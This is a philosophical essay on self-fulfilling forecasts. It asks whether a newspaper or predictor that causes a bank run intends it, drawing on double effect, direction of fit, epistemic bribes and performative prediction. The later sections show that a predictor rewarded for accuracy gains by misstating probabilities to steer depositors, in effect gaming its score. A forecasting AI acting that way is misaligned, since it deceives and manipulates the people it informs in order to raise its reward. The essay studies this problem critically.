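The fat man's death is also useless to the potholers, who want only the space he occupies, so they can hope to deny that they intend it. The forecaster can't deny intending the bank's failure, even on the narrow conception, because its prediction would be wrong if the bank only seemed to fail. *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) defends a strict view on which we intend only our end and the means we take to be necessary for it, however certain or inseparable the other effects may be. On this view, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the blast but not to die, because his plan would succeed completely even if he somehow survived. The forecaster still intends the bank's failure on this view, since its plan would fail if the bank survived.

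A forecaster that wants only to be judged right can use Bennett's manoeuvre, but the reply to the terror bomber still applies. Suppose the judges of a forecasting contest check only the regulator's list of closed banks. The forecaster would then be judged right even if a clerk had listed the bank by mistake, so it could say that it aimed only at an entry on the list. The reply applies because the forecaster expected the bank to get onto the list by failing.

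When a forecast is a probability, its accuracy is less closely tied to the outcome. If the newspaper correctly publishes a 0.9 chance of a run on Oesterheld and colleagues' hypothetical bank, no run follows one time in ten. If accuracy means matching the resulting probability, the forecast is accurate even then, because it correctly reflects how ready depositors are to panic. The run itself is a further effect. A predictor that aims at this kind of accuracy may therefore be able to deny that it intended the run, but if it relied on its article to make depositors readier to panic, it can't deny that it intended that. A forecaster that wants a high score has a stake in the run itself, because under the quadratic rule a forecast of 0.9 earns 0.98 if the run happens and loses 0.62 if it doesn't.

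The second link cannot by itself make an outcome intended, however tight it is. The doctor who correctly predicts a patient's death has the same link to the death but does not intend it. Closeness can only extend an existing intention. Closeness matters for the aware and selective forecasters because they were relying on their readers' withdrawals to make their forecasts right. The question is whether they can admit this and still deny that they were relying on the withdrawals to bring down the bank.

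### Effects that no one could separate

Most attempts to solve the closeness problem widen what counts as intended. Pruss (2020) compares intentions to arrows and wrongful effects to targets, so widening the intention is like using a broader arrow, which hits more easily. The difficulty is to count the death the potholers cause as intended without also counting the civilian deaths the tactical bomber causes.

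One possible standard counts an effect as intended if what the agent plainly intends logically entails it. Bennett rejected this standard, and FitzPatrick agrees that it covers too little, since a crushed skull does not logically entail even a serious injury. It does cover the forecaster's case, because "the bank will fail by Friday" cannot be true unless the bank fails. But it also covers too much. Pruss (2006) points out in *Plans and their Accomplishment* that every report of anything he has done entails that 2 + 2 = 4, which he has never accomplished. The truth of the newspaper's forecast likewise entails that the bank existed, which the forecaster did not intend.

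Causal inevitability is no better as a test. It counts an effect as intended if what the agent intends is bound to produce it. FitzPatrick objects that the bystander in the standard trolley case may be certain that the person on the side track will die, yet that death is not part of the plan. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, who surveyed the main proposals in 2015, raise a similar objection, which the essay *The Doctrine of Double Effect* summarises. The test implies that the tactical bomber acts wrongly, and so does a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb knowing that the fetus will die, but defenders of double effect want to permit both acts. It also implies that an editor acts wrongly in truthfully reporting that a bank has gambled away its deposits, so that readers can save what they can, if the editor knows that the report will make the bank fail. Nor does the test apply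 to the forecaster's second link, because the failure and the truth of the forecast are not cause and effect.

Bennett suggested, with limited enthusiasm, asking what an ordinary person would find inconceivable. We can imagine bombs accurate enough to spare the neighbours, but we have no idea what it would be like to destroy a baby's head without killing the baby. Delaney objects that he can't tell how to apply this test to new cases. It is easy to apply to the forecaster, since no one can conceive of a bank that stays open after a true forecast that it would close.

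McMahan gives a reason not to count closely connected outcomes as intended too readily. Suppose our only defence against a murderer is a flame-thrower fired at close range. He finds it plausible that we could fire it intending only to stop the attacker. Yet being burnt to death is about as close to being stopped in this case as being killed is to looking dead in the terror bomber's. If he is right, any standard that counts the terror bomber as intending to kill may also count people acting in self-defence as intending to kill. The forecaster can't appeal to the self-defence case, because the defender would have everything they wanted if the attacker collapsed and later recovered, whereas a forecast is accurate only if the predicted outcome happens.

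### Parts of a target and parts of an end

FitzPatrick proposes that an agent can't call a harm merely foreseen if what the agent intends constitutes the harm rather than just causing it. A bystander who turns the trolley causes the death of the person on the side track. But when trapped potholers blow up the fat man blocking the exit of their cave, his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed. FitzPatrick compares this to aiming at a spot on a target, which nobody can do without aiming at the target. He applies the test to states of affairs rather than acts, because turning the trolley and killing the person on the side track may be a single act under two descriptions. If being the same act were enough, the bystander would count as intending the death, just as the potholers do.

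Under this test, someone who cuts an attacker on Monday to escape need not intend the attacker's death from bleeding on Tuesday, since the death is a distinct event. A surgeon who removes a cancerous womb need not intend the fetus's death, even if it follows at once, because removing the womb is not the same event as the fetus dying. But a bomber who flattens a whole district to kill one militant can't say he was aiming only at the militant, because destroying the district includes destroying the people in it.

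On this account, a newspaper that forecast only a run could deny intending the bank's failure on Thursday, much as the person with the knife can deny intending the death on Tuesday. If the newspaper forecast the failure itself, the link between failure and truth would be constitutive, as FitzPatrick requires. But in the cave, what the agents intend constitutes the harm, whereas at the bank the harm helps to constitute what the agent intends. FitzPatrick's marksman aims at a spot on the target and thereby at the target. The forecaster aims at accuracy, which corresponds to the whole target, and the question is whether it thereby aims at the failure, which corresponds to one of the spots.

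Someone can intend a whole without intending each of its parts. A person who buys a house with a damp cellar intends to own the house, but hardly intends to own a damp cellar, and a collector who bids for a box of forty books to get one of them need not intend to own the rest. Delaney suggests that when a harm is tightly bound to someone's means, the person may have one complex intention that covers both, such as to detonate the bombs and kill the civilians. He recognises that inferring an intention to do each of A and B from an intention to do both together requires a strong principle. He adopts the principle provisionally, but suspects it would be better to say that the agent has taken on the harm as an unwelcome end.

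A weaker principle is enough for the forecaster, namely that someone who intends a whole intends the parts their aim requires. The buyers would be just as content without the cellar or the other thirty-nine books. But the forecast comes true only if the newspaper said the bank would fail by Friday and the bank does so, and both parts are required. The newspaper supplied the first part by publishing, which left only the failure to be achieved. Similarly, someone who buys a pair of gloves intends to get the left one, and this is even clearer if they already own the right one and are looking for its match.

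The failure is therefore a component of the forecaster's end rather than, strictly speaking, a means to it, as the withdrawals were. The doctrine may still apply to the failure, even though the forecaster never sought it for its own sake. The doctrine covers whatever an agent intends, and Pruss argues that we may intend things in ways other than as means or as ends. If someone offers us ten dollars to send a nerve signal to our hand, we clench the hand. We clench it on purpose, even though the clenching isn't a means to the signal, because the signal causes it.

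The forecaster might appeal to FitzPatrick's exception for links that exist only by convention. For example, a lecturer who gives a student an F may know that the grade makes the student ineligible for financial aid under university rules. The lecturer can still say that the grade was deserved and that the loss of aid is the administration's doing. A forecast of failure is also true partly by convention, since English speakers might have used the word "fail" for something else. But the lecturer would be glad to see the rule abolished, while the forecaster depends on the convention, because it chose the word for its meaning.

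The exception may help more with the losses that follow the failure. Depositors lose savings only if no insurer repays them, and the law determines which creditors bear the remaining losses. The forecast would be just as accurate if everyone got their money back, so the forecaster can deny that it intended the losses while admitting that it intended the failure. Excuses of this type call for some caution, though. Delaney quotes the philosopher Alison McIntyre's warning that if an agent could disown a harm simply by pointing out that its harmfulness was not what made it useful, double effect would prohibit only the plans of "sadists, torturers and psychopaths".

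Nelkin and Rickless object that FitzPatrick never defines constitution, so we can't be sure how to classify new cases. FitzPatrick acknowledges that he gives no definition. He thinks one would be artificially precise, and that grey areas no more undermine his distinction than dusk undermines the difference between day and night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear resolution of the closeness problem has emerged, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that its strongest version, a dilemma, remains unsolved. A flat forecast is easier to handle than the general problem, because anyone who understands "the bank will fail by Friday" knows what would make it true without a theory of constitution.

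### Depositors as a guide

Delaney also describes a way for harm to become intended without being useful. A pilot wants to destroy a munitions cache but cannot locate it directly, so he aims by the movements of civilians nearby, though their deaths don't help him. Tuna fishermen do something similar when they follow dolphins, which are easy to see, and cast their nets over them to catch the tuna swimming below. Delaney thinks that the pilot and the fishermen turn their victims into targets, and that this can be enough to make the killing intended. He grants that reasonable people may disagree about both cases.

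Depositors guide the selective forecaster much as the civilians guide the pilot, since it chose its forecast by studying their reactions. But using people as a guide can't be enough, because anyone who forecasts human affairs has to do it. In the doomed bank version, the forecaster draws its conclusion from watching the companies pull out their deposits, and this harms no one. The pilot's case is disturbing because he sends the bombs where the civilians lead him. The comparison therefore fits only a forecaster that studies people its article will then affect.

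In Markoc's example, a bomber flying above the clouds takes civilian deaths as a sign that he has hit the munitions plant. Delaney calls the wish for such a sign an evidentiary desire. It usually arises after the act and motivates nothing, but Delaney thinks we may judge the bomber differently if he uses the deaths to decide whether to go back and bomb again.

By Thursday the forecaster, too, is hoping for news that the bank has closed. It wants the closing itself, though it might describe this as a wish for evidence. The bomber's success was the destruction of the plant, and the deaths were only a sign of it. News of the bank's closing is also a sign that the forecaster was right, but the closing is what it predicted. Even before publishing, the forecaster wanted its forecast to come true, and it chose the forecast accordingly.

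### An aim that names no bank

The forecaster's best reply is that its aim did not involve the bank. It may say that it only wanted what it said to be true. That aim is general, so a true forecast of rain would have satisfied it just as well.

Pruss discusses excuses of this type in his 2006 paper. An eccentric magnate promises to give billions to famine relief if we creep into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal we see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. We protest that we intended to kill a mammal, not a human being. In another example, a chief executive orders a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and the subordinate bombs a competitor's offices. Pruss admits that the excuse about the zookeeper sounds like sophistry, but argues that it is correct about intention. We usually intend something more general than the particular event that results. Learning which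 particular thing will happen changes our intention only if it helps to explain what we do. A ruthless executive who hears about the planned bombing may find it irrelevant to the decision, in which case the intention stays the same.

Pruss revises double effect so that it applies to what agents accomplish, including the particular event that fulfils a general plan, whether or not they intended that event. On this view, the forecaster would be responsible for the bank's failure even if it were correct in claiming not to have intended it.

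The claim might be correct in some cases. Suppose a colleague writes several forecasts, checks that each would come true if published, and seals them in envelopes. The forecaster picks one and has it printed unread. It wants whatever is inside to be true, but it doesn't intend any bank to fail. Now suppose it opens the envelope first, reads that the bank will fail, and has the forecast printed anyway. On Pruss's reasoning, its intention may be unchanged, because it would have published whatever it found. Many people will feel that its intention has changed, just as they feel that someone who knowingly shoots a zookeeper intends to kill a human being. This case is hard, and the appeal to a general aim has some force here.

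The aware forecaster can't claim as much, because it had to check for itself whether this particular sentence would come true, and the answer was yes only because readers would empty the bank. The fact that the zookeeper was human did not help explain the shot. But any explanation of why the newspaper printed "the bank will fail" and not "the bank will survive" has to include the failure that the article was going to cause. The forecaster plays the roles of both the executive and the subordinate, and a subordinate who has chosen to plant a bomb cannot say that he intended only to win the contract.

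The newspaper's owner, who tells the forecaster to be right and leaves the rest to it, has only a general aim and so doesn't intend any particular outcome. The same is true of the forecaster when it adopts its routine, before it has considered any particular bank. This defense no longer applies once the forecaster has to choose what to print and knows how each choice would come true.

The newspaper could still insist that it only wanted to say what was going to be true, not to make anything true. Epistemologists similarly distinguish believing what is true from acquiring true beliefs. But the bank was going to fail only if the newspaper predicted that it would.

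## Aiming to say what is true and aiming to make what one says true

A forecaster that aims at accuracy may be trying to predict what will happen or trying to make its prediction come true. This ambiguity is harmless in weather forecasting, because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. The newspaper that says it only wanted to print what was going to be true is claiming the first aim, and its excuse depends on whether it could have had that aim.

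### The shopping list and the detective's record

Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in her book *Intention* (1957) with an example that Konek and Levinstein quote in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both the list and the detective's record, but the man has put margarine in his basket. The man's mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. The detective's mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world fits it.

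A forecast, like the detective's record, is mistaken if it doesn't match the facts. If the newspaper predicts a run and the depositors stay at home, the mistake is in the forecast, not in what the depositors did. The same standard applies when the forecast causes the run. Antill (2016) makes a similar point in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, arguing that whether a belief is correct depends on the facts even when the belief caused them. He is answering the objection that a self-fulfilling belief can't really be a belief because the facts depend on it, and he replies that this objection rests on confusing causal dependence with the way a belief's correctness depends on the facts.

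We can therefore infer little about a forecaster's aim from the forecast's direction of fit. Suppose the detective wants a flawless notebook, and the man can read it over her shoulder and tends to buy whatever he sees there. She writes "butter" and he buys butter. Her notebook is still a record, and would be wrong if he took margarine, but she has used it as a shopping list. Nobody could discover this by comparing the notebook with the basket. King and Mertens remark that a history of accuracy seems to count in a predictor's favor, and the detective would have an excellent one.

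### Velleman's epistemic freedom

The philosopher J. David Velleman thinks that all of us do something like this whenever we make up our minds. According to Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Velleman takes an intention to be a self-fulfilling belief, the belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) gives the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is somewhat inclined to do each. According to Velleman, she also has a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it, which gives her an extra motive to do whatever she expects to do. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, that motive may be enough to keep her up, and the same is true of going to bed.

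Tamsin can thus affirm either of two incompatible statements "without risk of being wrong". Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, and it does not require ignorance of what will happen. In a case he adapts from Anscombe, a doctor predicts where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse will go wherever the doctor says. The doctor may have conclusive evidence about where the patient will end up, but part of that evidence shows that he would also have been right if he had named somewhere else, within reason. But the predictor must know that the belief would make itself true. Tamsin is not free to believe that she will go to bed if she has evidence that someone has glued her to her armchair.

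In Oesterheld and colleagues' hypothetical bank example, the forecaster can choose among three probabilities of a run, each of which would be correct if published. The forecaster already knows how depositors would respond to every published probability, so studying them further would not narrow the choice.

Tamsin's expectation influences her through her own wish to do what she expects, and she knows this. The newspaper's forecast, however, influences other people, who think they are reading a detective's record. If they knew that the newspaper could as truthfully have printed 0.1, they would learn much less about their bank from the figure of 0.9.

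### Predicting or deciding

When evidence leaves the choice open, it is unclear whether the forecaster is still predicting. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates predictions from decisions by the reasons that settle them. Suppose two players each expect to lose a match. One has predicted it, by asking whether she will lose and considering evidence such as how good her opponent is. The other has decided to throw the match, by asking whether to lose and considering what can be said for losing.

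The selective forecaster decides by this standard. It chose to predict a run because frightened depositors are easier to predict than calm ones. That gives a forecaster with its aims a reason to want a run, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

The aware forecaster is harder to classify, because it checked the evidence before printing "run". But "no run" would have passed the same check, so the evidence did not determine which prediction it printed. The forecaster chose one without preferring it to the other, just as the burglar who enters the first unlocked house has no preference for that house.

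Hieronymi also separates being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness and be able only to plan around it, because nothing they do will change whether they get it. Someone who knows that they will accept a job offer is certain of the outcome, but it still depends on them. In the doomed bank case, the forecaster can't affect the run and can only report it. At a sound bank, the outcome depends on the forecaster, however sure it is that it will print "run" and that a run will follow. If it says that it merely reported what was coming, it is like the people whom Jean-Paul Sartre accused of bad faith, who pretend that a prediction about their own conduct leaves them nothing to decide.

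The forecaster cannot decide whether depositors withdraw, though. Hieronymi points out that we can ask whether any person will do something, but only that person faces the question of whether to do it. The forecaster predicts what depositors will decide after reading each possible forecast, and then decides which forecast they will read.

Fernandes objects that Velleman's self-fulfilling beliefs are at most justified after they have been formed. Before Tamsin makes up her mind, she knows that if she believed she was going to stay up, she would be right, but that is not evidence that she is going to stay up. Once she has the belief, it gives her part of the evidence she lacked, but too late to guide her. Fernandes concludes that Velleman covertly relies on an ability to believe things at will, which needs explaining at least as much as the freedom he wanted to explain. She finds it more promising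 to say that Tamsin feels free partly because she does not yet know what she will decide.

This objection is strong against a theory of belief but weaker against a newspaper, which can print sentences at will. Velleman's picture may therefore suit publishers better than believers. But that doesn't help the newspaper's excuse, because if it was free to print either forecast and be right, it can't say that the evidence made it print "run".

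### The toothbrush

Antill thinks that talk of epistemic freedom conflates two aims, acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. Normally, you can't pursue one without pursuing the other. To establish that you would be right to believe that it is raining, you have to establish that it is raining. But with a self-fulfilling belief, you can establish that you would be right without establishing that what you would believe is true. When several beliefs would each be self-fulfilling, any of them will do if you only aim to acquire a true belief. But if you aim to believe what is true, knowing that each would be true if you believed it gives you no reason to believe one rather than another.

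In an example from Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, your toothbrush is good for another month, and you have strong evidence that you will use it again. You also have good evidence that if you firmly believed you would never use it again, you would throw it away and never use it again. The belief would be true if you held it, but it is plainly not rational.

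Marxen explains why by connecting belief with action. He argues that if it is rational to believe something, it is rational to act as if it is probably true. A driver whose passenger has an excellent sense of direction can rationally believe her when she says that the next exit is fastest, and so can rationally take it. He includes "probably" because even a rational belief may not justify every bet. A woman who believes on her parents' word that she was born in England should not stake her home on it to win a dollar. If you were probably never going to use your toothbrush again, it would make sense to buy a new one on the way home. As things are, buying one makes no sense, so the belief that you will never use your toothbrush again fails Marxen's condition.

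The same reasoning applies to the bank. On Sunday night the forecaster has savings in the bank and has not yet chosen what to print. It knows that "run" would come true if printed. This alone gives it no reason to move its savings, because the bank is sound and there may be no run. Once it has decided to print "run", it would be wise to move them, but it would then be relying on its own decision.

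In *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, Marxen argues that two attractive principles conflict. The first is that if a claim is rational to believe, so is any weaker claim made by adding "or" and another claim. The second is that it is rational to believe whatever is likely to be true if believed. A newspaper would face a similar conflict if it counted a sentence as fit to print whenever printing it would make it true. It could print "There will be a bank run" if printing that would cause one. "There will be a bank run or a flood" follows from that sentence, but it might puzzle readers without alarming them, in which case it would probably be false and the newspaper could not print it. Marxen gives up the second principle and concludes that rationality is a guide to "belief-independent truth", meaning truth that doesn't depend on our believing it.

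This conclusion is awkward for a public forecaster. In the earlier example, a candidate's chance of winning is 0.9 but falls once a newspaper publishes that figure. A forecaster that tracked only what was true independently of its forecast would have to publish 0.9, even though the figure would predictably be wrong by the time anyone read it.

Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, makes a similar point about belief. Suppose a speaker will overrun if he believes that he will finish on time, and will finish on time if he doesn't believe it. He doesn't believe it now, so his evidence suggests that he will finish on time. If he ought to believe whatever his current evidence makes likely, he ought to believe this, but as soon as he did, he would have to give the belief up. Roth thinks that a genuine permission would not disappear as soon as someone acted on it. Roth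 concludes that we should believe what it would be best to believe, taking into account how the belief would affect its own truth.

Roth seems right about this much, at least for forecasts. To state a candidate's actual chance of winning accurately, a forecaster has to allow for how readers will react to the forecast, because their reactions can change that chance. It could avoid this by instead publishing a claim that readers' reactions can't make false, such as "had we published nothing, this candidate's chance would have been 0.9".

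### Greaves's cases and the reply from direction of fit

Epistemic consequentialists hold that we should judge beliefs by the accuracy that having them would bring about. Hilary Greaves tested this view in 2013 with cases in which beliefs change the facts. Konek and Levinstein analyse the most troublesome one in detail. Emily sees a child playing on the grass, while ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If she believes to degree x that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x. Emily has to settle on a degree of belief that there is a child in front of her, and on one for each of the other ten coming out.

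Konek and Levinstein measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between a degree of belief and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Adding these penalties up, and assuming that Emily matches her beliefs about the ten to their actual chances, we get the following:

- If she believes her eyes, x is 1. She has no penalty for the first child, but each of the others is as likely as not to come out. The best she can do is to believe to degree 0.5 that each will, at a cost of 0.25 per child, so her total penalty is 2.5.
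- If she is certain that the first child isn't there, x is 0. This costs her 1, but all ten of the others will come out and she can be certain of that too, so her total penalty is 1.

In general, Emily's expected penalty is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest when x is 0. A consequentialist who looks at overall accuracy seems forced to say that she should disbelieve in a child who is in plain view. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe", and most people think accepting it would be irrational.

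Konek and Levinstein reply by distinguishing the act of adopting a belief from the state of having it. They assess acts by their effects, so if Emily cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is the best thing she can do. They assess states of belief by how well they fit the world. Once she has taken the bribe, Emily has conclusive evidence that the child is there, and should recognise that she would be more accurate if she changed that one belief and left the rest alone. She therefore prefers another state to her own, which makes her epistemically irrational. On their view, only the assessment of states bears on epistemic rationality. Building the Large Hadron Collider also made people's beliefs more accurate, but declining to build a collider does not make anyone's beliefs irrational.

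They compare two ways of giving your partner a birthday present she wants. You could pay attention to her and buy what she seems to want most, or you could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill will probably produce a better match, but it does so the wrong way round, by changing her desires to fit the present. They say that good epistemic policies secure accuracy "in the right way", by fitting beliefs to the world.

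Greaves's other cases have the same structure as a public forecast, with a person's confidence in place of the published number. Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Alice has an insecure boss, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her confidence that she will get it. Konek and Levinstein add a version in which her chance of promotion is 1 if her confidence is below one half and 0 otherwise.

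| Case | Chance that results from confidence p | Least inaccurate confidence to adopt, judged as an act | States that pass Konek and Levinstein's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's leap | p | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Alice's promotion | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alice's all-or-nothing boss | 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | None |

The states that pass Konek and Levinstein's test are exactly the fixed points, so the test can rule out a forecast that would be wrong once published, but it gives no way to choose between several that would be right. Bob passes whatever he believes. If he chooses his confidence as an act, however, he does best by being certain that he will fall or certain that he won't, because his expected penalty is p(1 − p), where p is his confidence. If he is certain that he will fall, and falls as a result, his forecast is perfectly accurate.

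Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory’s Difficult Future*, doubts that Konek and Levinstein can keep the idea that rational belief is a means to accuracy. He imagines a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market price, where the new one will lose more value once bought. A car's value to the trader is its price, however it came to have that price. The trader would still be foolish to ignore how buying a car affects its price. Likewise, if the aim is to acquire accuracy, we need a further reason to ignore how adopting a belief affects its accuracy.

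Marxen opposes taking bribes, but he thinks the mistake was to suppose that epistemic rationality aims at acquiring accuracy at all. He also describes a student, Sony, whose course requires unpleasant preparatory work. Sony will do the work, and then do well, unless he becomes too pessimistic, and his record suggests a 50% chance of that. It seems rational for him to be 50% confident that he will do badly, which gives him an inaccuracy of 0.25 under the squared measure. If he made himself certain that he would do badly, he would almost certainly skip the work and do badly, and his inaccuracy would be almost zero. A consequentialist therefore has to recommend that he become certain he will do badly.

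The consequentialist Richard Pettigrew answers that our preference for following the evidence is a rule of thumb that is reliable except in bizarre cases like Emily's. But Sony's case and a newspaper's forecast about a bank are not bizarre. Roth suggests a compromise in which a belief gets no credit for making other beliefs accurate. This removes Emily's bribe, but still leaves Bob free to believe that he will succeed or that he will fail.

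### What a predictor's readers can be a means to

Both sides of this dispute are mainly concerned with beliefs, but publishing a forecast is an act. Konek and Levinstein's reply therefore protects the forecaster less than it may seem to. Their standard applies to what the forecaster privately thinks will happen. They would judge its choice of what to print like any other act, by what the choice causes and what the forecaster wants. A forecaster that wants accuracy and prints "run" because readers will make it true is doing what Emily does when she takes the bribe. The consequentialists agree that an agent can pursue accuracy this way, but the two sides disagree about whether doing so could make a belief epistemically rational.

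So readers' reactions can be a means if the forecaster wants to bring about accuracy, such as a true forecast in its archive. If it only wants to avoid printing anything false, their reactions can rule out a forecast, as they rule out 0.3 in Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example. But they don't help it achieve that aim, since printing nothing would have worked just as well. The aware forecaster can't say the same, because it wanted a true forecast and only its readers' reactions could make one true.

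A forecaster that only refuses to print falsehoods needs another reason to choose when it must publish one of several forecasts that would come true. Antill thinks that when a belief is self-fulfilling, we should believe whatever would be best if true, because we are deciding what will be true, not discovering it. Hungry children, for example, ought to believe that they will be fed. He insists that the reason must show something good about what we believe, and not just about our believing it. On this view the newspaper should print "no run", since it is better for the bank to survive. It would then be relying on its readers' calm as a means to saving the bank. The selective forecaster can't defend itself this way, because a run is no better for the fact that frightened people are easy to predict.

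## Two ways to reduce error: fitting the world and moving it

A forecaster that frightens people can get a higher score, because frightened people are easier to predict. We can calculate how much higher for the hypothetical bank that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, but we need two definitions of the best forecast, which researchers on performative prediction call stability and optimality.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

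A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces. Suppose the newspaper publishes a 0.9 chance of a run at each of many similar banks, and runs follow at nine out of ten. If the newspaper treats those results as fixed, no other number would have scored better than 0.9, so it has no reason to change its forecast. A forecast is performatively optimal if it scores best when we judge each possible forecast by the results it would cause.

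Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecast p when the true probability of a run is q, and let f(p) be the probability of a run when the forecast is p. A forecast p* is stable if S(p, f(p*)) is highest at p = p*, and optimal if S(p, f(p)) is highest at p = p*. The test for stability holds the probability of a run fixed while p varies, whereas the test for optimality lets it change with p. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f.

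Stability and optimality coincide when forecasts influence nothing. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that otherwise neither implies the other, and that stability is much easier to check. The newspaper can tell whether 0.9 is stable just from the results that followed when it published 0.9, but to tell whether 0.9 is optimal, it would have to know what would have followed every other forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing we hear challenges our beliefs, even though a better forecast may exist.

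The usual way to look for a stable forecast is retraining, which means fitting the forecast to the latest results, publishing it, collecting new results and fitting again. For a single bank, this is the repeated revision described earlier, which ends at 0.1 or 0.9 depending on which side of 0.6 it starts. Retraining settles at a fixed point if it starts close enough and the slope of f there is between -1 and 1. The slope is 0.4 at the lowest fixed point and 0.64 at the highest, so small errors shrink around both. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so small errors grow and the fixed point is unstable.

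Retraining may also never reach a stable forecast. In the social distancing example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers act only on forecasts above one half. A forecast of 1 therefore leads them to act, which keeps cases low, so the next forecast is 0. They don't act on that forecast, many cases follow, and the forecast returns to 1.

### The bank's scores

Under the quadratic rule, an accurate forecast of q has an expected score of q² + (1 − q)², and a forecast of p scores 2(p − q)² less. A forecaster that can influence q can therefore raise its score in two ways, which the table shows separately. It can bring p closer to q, or it can move q toward 0 or 1, where an accurate forecast scores higher.

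| Published probability of a run | Probability that results | Score for an accurate forecast of that probability | Loss from missing it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | 0.629 | 0.006 | 0.623 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.705 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

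If the newspaper had to publish one of the three correct forecasts, the rule would score 0.1 and 0.9 equally, and both above 0.6, because depositors are harder to predict when a run is nearly as likely as not. Without that requirement, a forecast of 1 scores best, even though it is false, since the bank survives about one time in twenty.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a formula that separates the two sources of a gain. They state it for errors, but it works equally well for scores. If the newspaper replaces an old forecast with a new forecast p, the new score is

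S(p, f(old)) + [S(p, f(p)) − S(p, f(old))].

The first term is how well the new forecast would do if people kept behaving as they did under the old one, and raising it is learning. The term in brackets is what the change in their behaviour adds, and raising it is steering. The formula is a tautology, as the paper notes, but a useful one. For example, an online platform can learn which products its customers like, or steer them towards buying what suits the platform.

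Suppose the newspaper raises its forecast of a run from 0.9 to 1. If depositors behaved as before, its score would fall from 0.82 to 0.8, a loss of 0.02 from worse fit. But the new forecast alarms more of them, which raises the probability of a run to 0.946 and the score from 0.8 to 0.892. This gain of 0.092 from steering depositors exceeds the loss from worse fit.

The tie between 0.1 and 0.9 depends on the scoring rule. Another rule awards 2p − p² if the run happens and −p² if it doesn't. It is also strictly proper, because for any fixed q the expected score is q² − (p − q)², which is highest at p = q. But it gives the three correct forecasts expected scores of 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81. A forecaster graded this way has a strong reason to prefer a run, and the mirror-image rule would give it an equally strong reason to prefer calm. These rules would all produce the same weather forecasts, because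 forecasts don't affect the weather.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely correct

The problem also arises when influence is weak and only one forecast is correct, unlike in the bank example, which has three fixed points and a response designed to cause trouble. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, illustrated this in 2020 with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.65 after a forecast of 0.5, and rises by a quarter of any increase in the forecast. The only correct forecast is 0.7, which scores 0.58 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 0.8 makes the probability 0.725 and scores 0.59.

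Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper rule, and that if we draw the response function at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast almost surely isn't a fixed point, unless it is a forecast of complete certainty. Under the quadratic rule, this is because a small misstatement at a fixed point loses very little accuracy score, since the loss from missing is the square of a small number, while the gain from steering grows in proportion to the misstatement. At the correct forecast of 0.9, for example, the first 0.01 that the newspaper adds to its forecast raises the score by about 0.01, with almost no offsetting loss from missing. Honesty is best only if readers don't react to small changes in the forecast, or if the correct forecast is exactly one half, where a small change in the probability makes the event no easier to predict.

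Oesterheld and colleagues show that under the quadratic rule, such a forecaster's error is at most the slope of f at the forecast multiplied by the distance between the forecast and one half. In the bank example, the slope at 1 is 0.265, so the bound is about 0.13, and the actual error is 0.054. The bound can allow large errors. If f has a slope of one half and the only correct forecast is slightly above 0.5, the best-scoring forecast is 1, which overstates the probability by almost 25 percentage points.

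They also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the average error was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the five forecast probabilities and the five true ones. A quarter of the errors were larger than 0.138. These were toy models with linear responses, so the results are weak evidence of how inaccurate a real newspaper's forecasts would be, but they suggest that the problem is more than a curiosity.

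With only two outcomes, the right scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. The error depends on how sharply the curve of scores for accurate forecasts bends compared with how steeply it rises. If an accurate forecast of p scores e^(Kp), the error is at most the slope of f divided by K. But to keep errors within one percentage point when the slope can reach 1, K has to be 100, and a small misstatement near 2/3 then lowers the expected score about 17 million times as much as the same misstatement near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance.

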